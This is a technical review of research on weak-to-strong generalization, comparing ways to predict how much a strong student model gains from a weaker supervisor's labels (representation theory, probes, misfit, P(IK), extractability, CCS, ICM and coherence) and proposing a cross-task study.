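Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function on fixed representations with an L2 penalty. The supervisor learns from correct labels, and the student then learns from the supervisor's outputs. The theory predicts the prediction gap, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the strong ceiling's. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the gap is about the same as the student's error.

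Xue and colleagues divide each model's representation into two parts. The principal representation covers the directions in which a sample of the data reliably reflects the whole distribution, usually those in which activations vary a lot. The rest consists of many directions that each vary slightly and behave like noise. A model can use these directions to memorize its training examples, but this has almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs.

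For $n$ training inputs, let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of inner products between the principal representations of every pair of inputs. Each model then has a matrix

$$P = \tfrac{1}{n}K\big(\tfrac{1}{n}K + cI\big)^{-1}$$

where $c$ combines the penalty on the weights with a similar effect from the noise-like directions. Multiplying a list of labels by $P$ gives what the model would predict for these inputs after fitting its principal representation to the labels. A pattern in the labels that matches an eigenvector of $K/n$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks by the factor $\lambda/(\lambda + c)$. If $c$ is 0.1, a pattern with eigenvalue 1 keeps 91% of its size and a pattern with eigenvalue 0.001 keeps 1%.

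Write $P_w$ for the supervisor's matrix and $P_s$ for the student's. The part of the correct labels $\mathbf{y}$ that the supervisor fails to fit is $(I - P_w)\mathbf{y}$. The student picks up only as much of this error as its own principal representation can express, so

$$\text{prediction gap} \approx \Big\lVert P_s(I - P_w)\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\mathbf{y} \Big\rVert^2$$

with a remainder that vanishes as the datasets grow.

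### An example with one feature each

Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a label $y$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The student's only principal feature is $y$ itself. The supervisor's only principal feature is a mixture of $y$ and independent noise $\zeta$,

$$q = \sqrt{\eta}\,y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the signal. Both models also have a very large number of noise-like features.

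If $\eta$ is 0.6, the supervisor's best prediction is $\sqrt{0.6}\,q$, or $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$. Its error is $0.4y - 0.49\zeta$, with a mean square of $0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40$. The student has no principal feature for $\zeta$, so it learns only the $0.6y$ term, and its error is $0.4y$, with a mean square of 0.16.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) computes PGR with errors in place of accuracies. Here that gives $(0.40 - 0.16)/(0.40 - 0) = 0.6$, and in this example PGR always equals $\eta$. The student's only remaining error is that its predictions are 60% of the right size. If the task were to say whether $y$ is positive, the student would always be right and the supervisor would be right 78% of the time, for a PGR of 1. The same two models can therefore have very different PGRs under different metrics.

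On its training inputs, the student reproduces the supervisor's outputs almost exactly, including the $\zeta$ part, because it has far more noise-like features than examples. The memorized part has almost no effect on new inputs, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. Wu and Sahai proved in 2024 that benign overfitting can produce weak-to-strong gains for one data distribution, and Xue and colleagues give a more general condition. A student can therefore avoid its supervisor's errors without early stopping. But the overfitting that Burns and colleagues saw was harmful, so in terms of this theory, some of the supervisor's errors must have been within the student's principal representation.

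Changing the student's features in the example shows what the formula measures. The supervisor's error is 0.40 in every row.

| Student's principal features | What the student learns | Prediction gap | Ceiling's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | $0.6y$ | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| $y$ and $\zeta$ | $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$ | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| $\zeta$ | $0.49\zeta$ | 0.24 | 1 | 1.24 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

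The last student has a prediction gap of zero because it performs exactly as badly as its ceiling. The gap measures what a student loses by learning from weak labels, so a small gap indicates a good student only if the ceiling is good. The ceiling's error shows whether the student can express the target concept at all. The difference between the first two rows comes entirely from whether the student can express the supervisor's mistakes.

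### Forecasting without labels

The formula needs the correct labels, so Xue and colleagues replace it with an upper bound:

$$\text{prediction gap} \leq C\,\lVert P_s(I - P_w)\rVert^2$$

again up to a vanishing remainder. $C$ is the average squared label, which is constant for a given dataset. The norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of labels, so the bound assumes the worst possible labels. In the example above it gives 0.40, which is no better than the supervisor's own error. A second version uses $P_s(I - P_w)P_s$ and gives the exact value, 0.16. In the experiments the two versions predicted about equally well.

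To compute the matrices for real models, Xue and colleagues kept only the directions whose variance exceeded some fraction of the largest variance, and treated $c$ as a setting to tune. They ran three experiments, each with one student and many supervisors.

| Experiment | Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | three physical properties of molecules | linear layer |
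| Text embeddings | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | two sets of moral judgments | linear layer |
| Language models | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | whole model |

The reported Spearman correlation (the correlation between two rankings) between the norm and the student's error is high in all three experiments. The language-model experiment is the hardest test, because fine-tuning changes the representations that the theory treats as fixed. That experiment used activations from all layers of the pretrained models, after the last layer alone had given worse results. Even with the least favorable settings, the correlation stayed around 0.6 on all three datasets.

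That lower figure is safer to rely on. For their main results on language models, Xue and colleagues tried up to 98 combinations of settings on each dataset and reported the best. Finding the best combination requires the correct labels, which are needed to measure the students' errors, so the forecast is not entirely label-free. They used a single combination for all the molecular tasks and another for both embedding tasks. When they varied the settings in the embedding experiment, some gave lower correlations, though most were still clearly positive.

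The norm also predicted the student's error in cases where the supervisor's size did not. Among language-model supervisors with relatively small activations, the norm correlated strongly with the student's error, while size correlated poorly. In the molecular experiment, some supervisors with a hidden size of 64 produced better students than some with a hidden size of 128, probably because they had been pretrained for longer.

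Xue and colleagues compared the norm with the supervisor's size and dimension, but not with its accuracy, which is the obvious rival predictor because better supervisors generally produce better students. They also predicted the student's error rather than its gain. Suppose the ceiling's error is 10%. A supervisor with 40% error whose student has 28% gives a PGR of 0.40, while a supervisor with 20% error whose student has 17% gives a PGR of 0.30. A forecast that correctly ranks the second student as more accurate would therefore rank the PGRs in the wrong order.

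For salience, the bigger limitation is that the student never changes within an experiment. The norm ranks supervisors for that student, but like any label-free score, it can't rank concepts defined on the same texts. The original formula depends on the labels and could rank concepts, but computing it requires correct labels. As a compromise, Xue and colleagues suggest that future work compute the norm from representations specific to a topic such as honesty.

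### Following one student through pretraining

Yao and colleagues instead kept the supervisor fixed and varied the student, using 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were much smaller models, such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The tasks were to predict which of two replies people judged more helpful (HH-RLHF) and which was more harmless (CAI-Harmless). Each task had 4,000 examples for training on correct labels, 4,000 for weak labels and 4,000 for testing.

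Students went from failing to succeeding in both families and on both tasks. Pythia's students failed for about the first 15 snapshots. In both families, accuracy eventually leveled off, though it fluctuated a lot between snapshots.

Their theory predicts a threshold of this kind. It starts the student at the dominant direction that pretraining extracts. Pretraining doesn't determine the sign of that direction, so the student tries both signs and keeps the one that fits the weak labels better. This choice uses only one bit of information from the labels, which closely matches the idea that labels only have to point to the concept. The student then trains on the weak labels in the usual way.

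Near the target, the gradient pulls the student toward it with a force that grows with distance, while the supervisor's bias pushes with a force of at most $\phi$. If the pull grows with distance at rate $\mu$, it must exceed the bias's push whenever the student is farther than $\phi/\mu$ from the target. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias. The theorem guarantees this only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target, depending on the activation function, but simulations suggest that it holds for starting angles up to about 50 degrees.

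One simulation's result is less impressive than it looks. Its supervisor had a correlation of 0.5 with the target, and students that started with a correlation of 0.7 or more ended up well ahead of it. But those students were closer to the target than the supervisor before they saw any weak labels, at a distance of 0.77 or less compared with the supervisor's 1.00. Another simulation is more convincing because a student that started out worse than its supervisor overtook it, provided the learning rate was neither too small nor too large.

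### How well probe accuracy predicted the outcome

Yao and colleagues trained their probes on correct labels, using the last token's activations at each snapshot. They compared the last-layer probe's accuracy with the weakly trained student's accuracy over the first 50 snapshots. They used the loss on a standard pretraining evaluation as a rival predictor. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a linear fit on the predictor explains. The correlations with loss are negative because a lower loss is better.

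| Student and task | $R^2$, probe | $R^2$, loss | Spearman, probe | Spearman, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.49 |

They conclude that probes are substantially more predictive than loss, which is true for Pythia. The results for OLMo are mixed, because loss has the stronger Spearman correlation on CAI-Harmless and a marginally higher $R^2$ on HH-RLHF.

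The $R^2$ of 0.90 for Pythia corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.95, well above the Spearman correlation of 0.76. This gap can arise when the snapshots form two groups, early ones in which both scores are low and later ones in which both are high. The jump between the groups produces a high $R^2$ even if the probe ranks the snapshots within each group badly. A developer choosing among models that have all finished pretraining needs the probe to rank the later group well, but the statistics cover only the first 50 snapshots, so they provide little evidence of whether it does.

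Part of the correlation also follows from the setup. Yao and colleagues report the accuracy of a student that consists of a linear layer on top of a frozen model, so the student is itself a linear probe, trained on weak labels instead of correct ones. If the activations at some snapshot don't separate good replies from bad ones, this student and the probe trained on correct labels must both fail. Yao and colleagues also mention fine-tuning the models in their appendix, and if the lower layers did change, less of the correlation would follow from the setup.

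A high correlation with student accuracy is also compatible with no relation to PGR at all. The probe trained on correct labels is nearly the same thing as the strong ceiling in this setup. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and PGR is 0.5 at every snapshot:

| Snapshot | Probe or ceiling | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 62% | 61% | 0.5 |
| middle | 66% | 63% | 0.5 |
| late | 70% | 65% | 0.5 |

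Probe accuracy predicts student accuracy perfectly here ($R^2 = 1$), but the student recovers the same share of the gap every time. To show that salience affects this share, Yao and colleagues would have to correlate probe accuracy with PGR. Their data would allow this, since they also trained ceiling models.

Their result does support a weaker claim, that a student can't beat its supervisor on a concept missing from the student's activations. Training a probe would be a useful way to check for this beforehand, and it takes little compute. If the probe does no better than the supervisor even with plentiful correct labels, a linear layer trained on the supervisor's labels is unlikely to do better either. Full fine-tuning might still succeed, because it can change the activations.

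### Disagreement between student and supervisor

Other researchers have tried to predict weak-to-strong gains without measuring salience. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. They prove that

$$\text{student's error} \leq \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

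The proof treats each function as a point and measures error by squared distance. The functions that the student can express form a convex set (any mixture of two of them is also in the set), and training on weak labels finds the point in the set closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also in the set, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The later guarantee for the reverse KL divergence has the same form.

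The example with $y$ and $\zeta$ shows when this works. In the first row, the student learns $0.6y$ but not the supervisor's $0.49\zeta$, so the misfit is 0.24. This equals the gain, since the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16. In the second row, the misfit and the gain are both zero. The students in the last two rows have larger misfits, 0.36 and 0.60, but their errors exceed the supervisor's by 0.84 and 0.60. They disagree with the supervisor because they can't represent the target.

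Misfit therefore predicts the gain well only if the target concept is already linearly readable, which is one meaning of salience. Charikar and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem, whose extra error terms grow with the distance between the truth and the best function the student can express. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to the cross-entropy loss used in classification. If the student's functions don't form a convex set, they use mixtures of several student models, with an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

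In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. To choose among several supervisors, they suggest subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error and picking the supervisor with the lowest result. Measuring the error requires some correct labels, and the misfit is known only after the student has been trained on weak labels. Disagreement also predicted gains poorly on Burns and colleagues' chess puzzles, where it rose as PGR fell.

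### Error similarity and overlapping patterns

In 2025, Goel and colleagues proposed predicting the gains from how often the two models make the same mistakes. If a student trained on correct labels fails on the same questions as its supervisor, it can add little to what the supervisor knows. If it fails on different questions, it could correct many of the supervisor's mistakes. Unlike misfit, this overlap can be measured before the student is trained on the supervisor's labels. But identifying mistakes requires correct labels, and a student whose mistakes differ from the supervisor's might still copy its mistakes when trained on the supervisor's labels.

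Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for the cause of weak-to-strong gains in the data. Some examples contain both an easy pattern that the weak supervisor can learn and a hard one that only the stronger student can learn. Suppose the supervisor can recognize a program that crashes, and the student can also recognize a subtle error in a loop. The supervisor correctly labels programs with both faults because they crash, and the student learns from them that the loop error goes with "incorrect". The student can then mark down programs that have only the loop error, even though the supervisor would approve them. The share of examples with both patterns is the overlap density, and Shin and colleagues prove that the benefit of weak supervision depends on it. They also give an algorithm for finding such examples and for choosing among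 data sources.

On this account, a concept could be highly salient in the student and the student could still gain nothing, if no training example connects the concept to something the supervisor can recognize. This might explain differences between datasets that a probe on the student would not detect. The Overlap Density filter from Wen and colleagues' project uses a related idea.

### A classifier for what the student already knows

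Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure something closer to salience for each question. They train the student to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer. To make the training data, they have the student answer questions from a separate dataset with correct answers, using a prompt with four examples, and label a question "I know" if the student gets it right.

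During weak training, the student uses its own answer as the label if P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise it uses the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. With Qwen-14B as the student and Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, this raised PGR from 0.45 with naive fine-tuning to 0.71 on SciQ (science questions), from 0.18 to 0.41 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), and from 0.21 to 0.45 on CosmosQA (reading comprehension).

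Part of this gain has little to do with choosing labels. Lang and colleagues also trained the student to predict P(IK) but left the weak labels unchanged. PGR still rose to 0.64 on SciQ (about three quarters of the full gain), 0.33 on BoolQ (about two thirds) and 0.30 on CosmosQA (about one third). The extra training on a second dataset with correct answers evidently helps by itself.

Their results for naive fine-tuning are also useful because they compare several tasks with the same pair of models. The table includes results for the confidence loss as well. The last two rows give the ROC AUC of P(IK) for separating questions the student gets right from those it gets wrong. One row uses a classifier trained on questions from the same task, and the other uses a classifier trained on ARC, a set of science exam questions.

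| | SciQ | CosmosQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-2 as supervisor | 64.7% | 67.2% | 64.9% |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| PGR, GPT-2, naive | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| PGR, GPT-2, confidence loss | 0.61 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| PGR, Qwen-1.8B, naive | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| PGR, Qwen-1.8B, confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| AUC of P(IK), trained on the same task | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
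| AUC of P(IK), trained on ARC | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With GPT-2 as supervisor, the three tasks have similar supervisor accuracies and similar ceilings, yet PGR ranges from 0.04 to 0.46. A salience score should explain variation like this. The AUCs rank the tasks in the same order as the naive PGRs, but with only three tasks, a random ranking would match one time in six. AUC is also a doubtful measure of salience because it measures how well the student can distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, rather than how much it knows.

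The ranking of tasks by PGR also changes with the training method. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, CosmosQA has the higher PGR under naive fine-tuning, but BoolQ does with the confidence loss. A score that depends only on the student and the concept can't predict both rankings.

P(IK) also transfers badly to tasks unlike its training data. A classifier trained on ARC had an AUC of 0.64 on Winogrande's commonsense puzzles and 0.48, no better than chance, on GSM8K's math problems. These were the hardest tasks for the student, and a developer would most want such a classifier for hard tasks without known correct answers.

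### The missing comparison across tasks

There doesn't seem to be a published study that measures the salience of many concepts in advance and then compares the scores with PGR. The designs so far leave a gap:

| Design | Supervisor | Student | Concept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | varies | same | same within each test | student's error |
| Yao and colleagues | same | varies | same within each test | student's accuracy |
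| Missing study | same | same | varies | PGR |

A direct test could go as follows:

1. Choose one student, one supervisor and about 50 yes-or-no tasks with balanced classes, including several kinds of preference data.
2. Bring the supervisor to roughly the same accuracy on every task, for example by changing how many correct labels it trains on.
3. Before any weak training, draw the student's few-label curve for each task, at a layer and token position chosen beforehand.
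4. Draw a second curve with the supervisor's labels in place of the correct ones, to estimate how easily the student learns to predict its supervisor.
5. Fine-tune the whole student on the weak labels for a set number of steps, and another copy on correct labels. Repeat both with several random seeds.
6. Compute PGR and the gain in percentage points, leaving out tasks where the ceiling is close to the supervisor.
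7. Check whether the few-label score still predicts PGR after accounting for supervisor accuracy, ceiling accuracy, misfit and error similarity.

Fine-tuning the whole student avoids the built-in correlation in Yao and colleagues' experiment, where both classifiers were linear layers on the same activations. Another built-in effect works in the opposite direction, because more readable concepts tend to have higher ceilings and the ceiling is in the denominator of PGR. If every student gains 5 points over a supervisor at 65%, PGR is 0.5 with a ceiling of 75% and 0.2 with a ceiling of 90%. The few-label score should therefore be relative to the ceiling, such as the number of labels a probe needs to get halfway from 50% to the ceiling. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) uses another measure, the smallest number of leading directions in the student's features that keep at least 90% of its performance.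 The fewer of these directions a concept needs, the more salient it is.

Correlations measured across few tasks are imprecise. If the measured correlation were 0.5 across 22 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.76. With 50 tasks, it would run from about 0.26 to 0.68. EleutherAI has already done much of the compute-heavy work, with PGRs for 21 datasets using open models. Only the few-label curves for the pretrained student are missing, and these need one pass of each dataset through the model and some small regressions.

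Different tasks also use different texts, so a correlation might reflect the texts and not the concepts. To avoid this, researchers could define several concepts on the same texts, such as whether a reply is correct, polite or written in the first person, and train a supervisor of similar accuracy for each. For a stronger test, they could randomly choose half of the tasks, give the student generative fine-tuning on text from those tasks, adjust the ceilings, and see whether PGR rises most where the few-label curves rose most. If a third property, such as how often a concept comes up in pretraining text, caused both high salience and high PGR, the two would still correlate, but the randomized test could show that salience wasn't the cause.

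Such a study should also record the student's error when it trains directly on the small set of correct labels that the supervisor used. *Discrepancies are Virtue* defines the outperforming ratio as this error divided by the student's error after weak training. When the ratio is below 1, the developer would do better to skip the supervisor. If direct training gives an error of 0.10 and weak training 0.16, the ratio is 0.63. The ratio will often be below 1 for a concept that the student can learn from ten labels, so the concepts that score highest on few-label salience may be the ones for which weak supervision is least necessary.

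## Salient compared with what? Rival concepts that fit the same labels

A few-label curve measures one concept at a time, but a set of labels usually fits several concepts at least roughly. The student learns one of them, or a mixture, so we can't predict what it will learn from the target concept's score alone. We also need to know how easily the student could learn the rivals and how well each concept fits the labels.

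### Extractability against evidence

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested how these two factors combine. They wanted to explain a mistake BERT makes after fine-tuning on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. It predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes can read who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. In the training data, 90% of the examples with this kind of word overlap were labeled "entailment", so BERT was relying on a shortcut that was usually but not always right.

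Their controlled version has two features. The target feature always gives the correct label. The shortcut always accompanies the target in the initial training set, so the labels fit both equally well. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the training examples with counterexamples, in which the shortcut appears without the target.

They measured each feature's extractability by its description length, using the online code. Relative extractability is the shortcut's description length divided by the target's, so a value above 1 means the target is easier to learn than the shortcut.

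In a synthetic test, a small LSTM classified sequences of ten numbers. The researchers tried four targets, and the shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2. The lengths are for 200,000 labels.

| Target | Shortcut's length (thousands of bits) | Target's length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Starts with the same number twice | 0.42 | 175.74 |
| Has the same number twice in a row | 0.37 | 242.20 |
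| First number equals last number | 0.37 | 397.64 |

Sending the labels uncompressed would take 200,000 bits. The code was longer than that for the last two targets because the classifiers trained on the early blocks had overfitted. The LSTM made no errors on "contains a 1" once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples, but on "first number equals last number" it kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

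The main experiment used 20 datasets of generated English sentences, which the models had to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one dataset, the target feature was subject-verb agreement, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, and the same sentence with "wounds" has only the shortcut. For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the fine-tuned model's F1 score passed 0.99.

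The more extractable the target was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The Spearman correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. In most cases, relative extractability predicted the result better than the extractability of either feature alone. When the target was the more extractable feature, the models learned it even without counterexamples.

With 20 datasets, the 95% confidence interval for T5's correlation runs from about −0.3 to −0.9, and the datasets cover only three grammatical rules. Lovering and colleagues also updated all of the model's weights when they measured description length, so the measure and the outcome both come from fine-tuning the same model, which makes a correlation less surprising. They say they have not shown that extractability is the cause.

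Other studies have found similar preferences. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work in which image models, given two equally predictive features, typically represented whichever was easier to decode linearly before training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends this finding to reinforcement learning. It also summarizes *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), which found that GPT-3 favored sentiment over topic when interpreting the examples in its prompt.

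The preference for easy features is usually a problem in these studies, but it can help in weak supervision, where the target concept is the feature that fits the labels imperfectly. Lovering and colleagues found that models tend to use a feature that fits the labels imperfectly but is easy to extract instead of one that fits perfectly but is hard to extract. If correctness is the easy feature and the supervisor's judgment is the hard one, this tendency produces a weak-to-strong gain.

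### With no labels, the most prominent feature wins

If we take the labels away entirely, only the student's own preference among concepts remains. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from the 2022 paper *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the hope that this preference would favor the truth. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No", and trains a linear probe $p$ on the model's activations to minimize

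$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving both a probability of 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that minimizing the contrast-consistent search loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of words, both terms of the loss are zero if the probe outputs 1 for $x^+$ and 0 for $x^-$ when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. A real probe may be unable to compute every such property, so the one it finds depends on which properties it learns most easily.

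They tested this on movie reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other label-free methods, one that looks for the direction of greatest variance and one that looks for clusters, fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. The other two methods predicted the random word well, and many of the CCS probes predicted it perfectly.

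A more realistic version described a character, Alice, as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then added her opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may instead only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks" matches the word at the end of the text. In another experiment, the prompt only showed that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers, while the other methods mostly kept predicting the right ones.

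Sentiment remained in the activations throughout. In plots, the activations split first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by sentiment. Supervised logistic regression also worked well in all of the experiments. A probe with correct labels would therefore have given sentiment a high salience score both before and after the researchers added Alice's opinion, even though its rank among the concepts changed.

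### Searching for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the probe with the pretrained model's own predictions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled examples}\big) - I(D)$$

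The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model predicts each label when its prompt contains all the other examples and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both being labeled "true". Without this term, giving every example the same label could score well, and on preference data the search almost always ended with that labeling. The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the sum and $I(D)$.

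Trying every set of labels is impossible, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the best-scoring one.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
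5. Repeat from step 2, returning to earlier examples when needed.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama base models that learned from ICM's labels or from other sources. The tasks are to judge whether a math solution is correct (GSM8K), whether an answer is true or a common misconception (TruthfulQA), which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man wrote.

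| Task | CCS probe | ICM | GPT-4o's labels | Benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

The last column for Alpaca uses single judgments by crowdworkers, while the test labels are the majority vote of four people. The models also learned more from ICM's labels than from correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, so robustness to noise doesn't explain the results. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. Llama may have seen these benchmarks in pretraining. They can't check this, but its accuracy without examples was close to guessing.

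They also trained a reward model on 5,000 unlabeled pairs with the base version of Claude Sonnet 4, and used it to train an assistant. A stronger reward model scored this assistant about the same on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. The first assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

ICM does get one hint from people, because its prompts name the concept. Each Alpaca example, for instance, asks whether one reply is "more helpful and harmless" than the other. To test ICM without a useful hint, Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as better. The prompt asked which poem was better without mentioning the sun, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

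They describe this preference as not salient to the model. But it is probably very salient in the few-label sense, because a probe could learn to detect the word "sun" from a handful of examples. The model had no evidence connecting the sun with "better", and ten labels would provide it.

### Salience as a number of bits

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theory of why such searches work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

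$$\chi(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_{i-1}, y_{i-1})\big)$$

where $P$ comes from the pretrained model after it has seen the earlier answers, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. Changing the sign gives the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who has the same model. This is the sum behind the online code, but with the pretrained model itself as the predictor in place of a probe.

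We can define salience without a probe by calling a concept salient if its labels take few bits under the pretrained model. This definition doesn't require choosing a layer, penalty or probe size, and even the first labels take few bits if the model already gives the concept high probability. The number of bits still depends on the wording of the prompt. It also depends on the order of the examples, because real models only approximately satisfy the theory's assumption that order is irrelevant. Computing the number for a particular target concept still requires correct labels, though searching for the concept whose labels take the fewest bits doesn't.

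Suppose a model is given the question "Which poem is better?" and assigns probability 1/2 to "better" meaning skillfully written and about one in a million to it meaning that the poem mentions the sun. If each concept determines all the labels, encoding 100 of them takes 1 bit with skillful writing and about 20 bits with mentioning the sun, compared with 100 bits for random labels. Both concepts compress the labels well, but a label-free search for the shortest code would select skillful writing.

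A few labels can reverse this. Suppose each concept predicts the labels with 90% reliability. Every label that fits the sun but not skillful writing then adds $\log_2(0.9/0.1)$, or about 3.2 bits, in favor of the sun. Six such labels cancel the 19-bit difference, and a seventh makes the sun about nine times as likely. Lovering and colleagues measured the same trade-off between extractability and evidence.

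Unlike coherence, ICM's score measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, so it includes no penalty for choosing an unlikely concept. If Llama can infer the sun rule from 99 labeled pairs, it can predict the 100th label with almost no loss, and the sun labels could score as well as labels for skillful writing. ICM's failure might then come from its search, which starts with random labels and may never reach the sun labels. Computing the score of the correct sun labels would test this explanation.

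Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties based on description length, the one whose prior is closest to the process that generated the data maximizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available prior. They caution that maximizing a lower bound doesn't mean a method is the best in practice, and they didn't compare theirs with other kinds of penalty.

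Their experiments suggest that coherence and truth are related but distinct. A 0.6-billion-parameter judge gave higher probabilities to GPT-5's deliberately wrong math solutions than to its honest ones when it scored each alone. The honest solutions scored higher when the measure was how much solutions helped to predict one another, but natural errors might fit together better than deliberate ones. In another experiment, a search for coherent answers raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 100 math questions from 24.9% to 35.6%. In early runs, the search sometimes collapsed, which they attribute to over-optimization toward a narrow set of coherent but inaccurate answers.

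### When "what the supervisor would say" is cheap

The same arithmetic applies to weak supervision. Suppose, as an invented example, that the supervisor is right on 80% of its labels and that specifying correctness takes 5 bits. A student can describe the labels as "correctness, with exceptions", which takes those 5 bits plus 0.72 bits per label to record which ones are exceptions. Or it can describe them as "what the supervisor would say", which has no exceptions but may take more bits to specify.

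| Weak labels | Correctness, with exceptions | Supervisor's judgment, if unfamiliar | Supervisor's judgment, if familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 bits | 500 bits | 20 bits |
| 100 | 77 bits | 500 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 | 727 bits | 500 bits | 20 bits |

If the student knows little about the supervisor, correctness is the shorter description of the labels until there are about 690 of them. If the student can already predict the supervisor's judgments well, correctness is shorter only up to about 20 labels. Fine-tuning doesn't minimize the total description length exactly, and stopping early changes the outcome, but the comparison shows how a rival concept can cancel the advantage of a salient target.

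Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency and list it as one of the two main ways their experiment differs from supervising superhuman models. Small models' judgments were unfamiliar to their students, but human judgments will probably be familiar to future models, so a model trained on human labels might give human-level answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore be too optimistic and suggest checking them by having third graders supervise strong models.

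Farquhar and colleagues explain that a model would have these features because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps it predict text on the internet. Those beliefs are about as consistent as knowledge, so adding more consistency requirements to a label-free method wouldn't rule them out.

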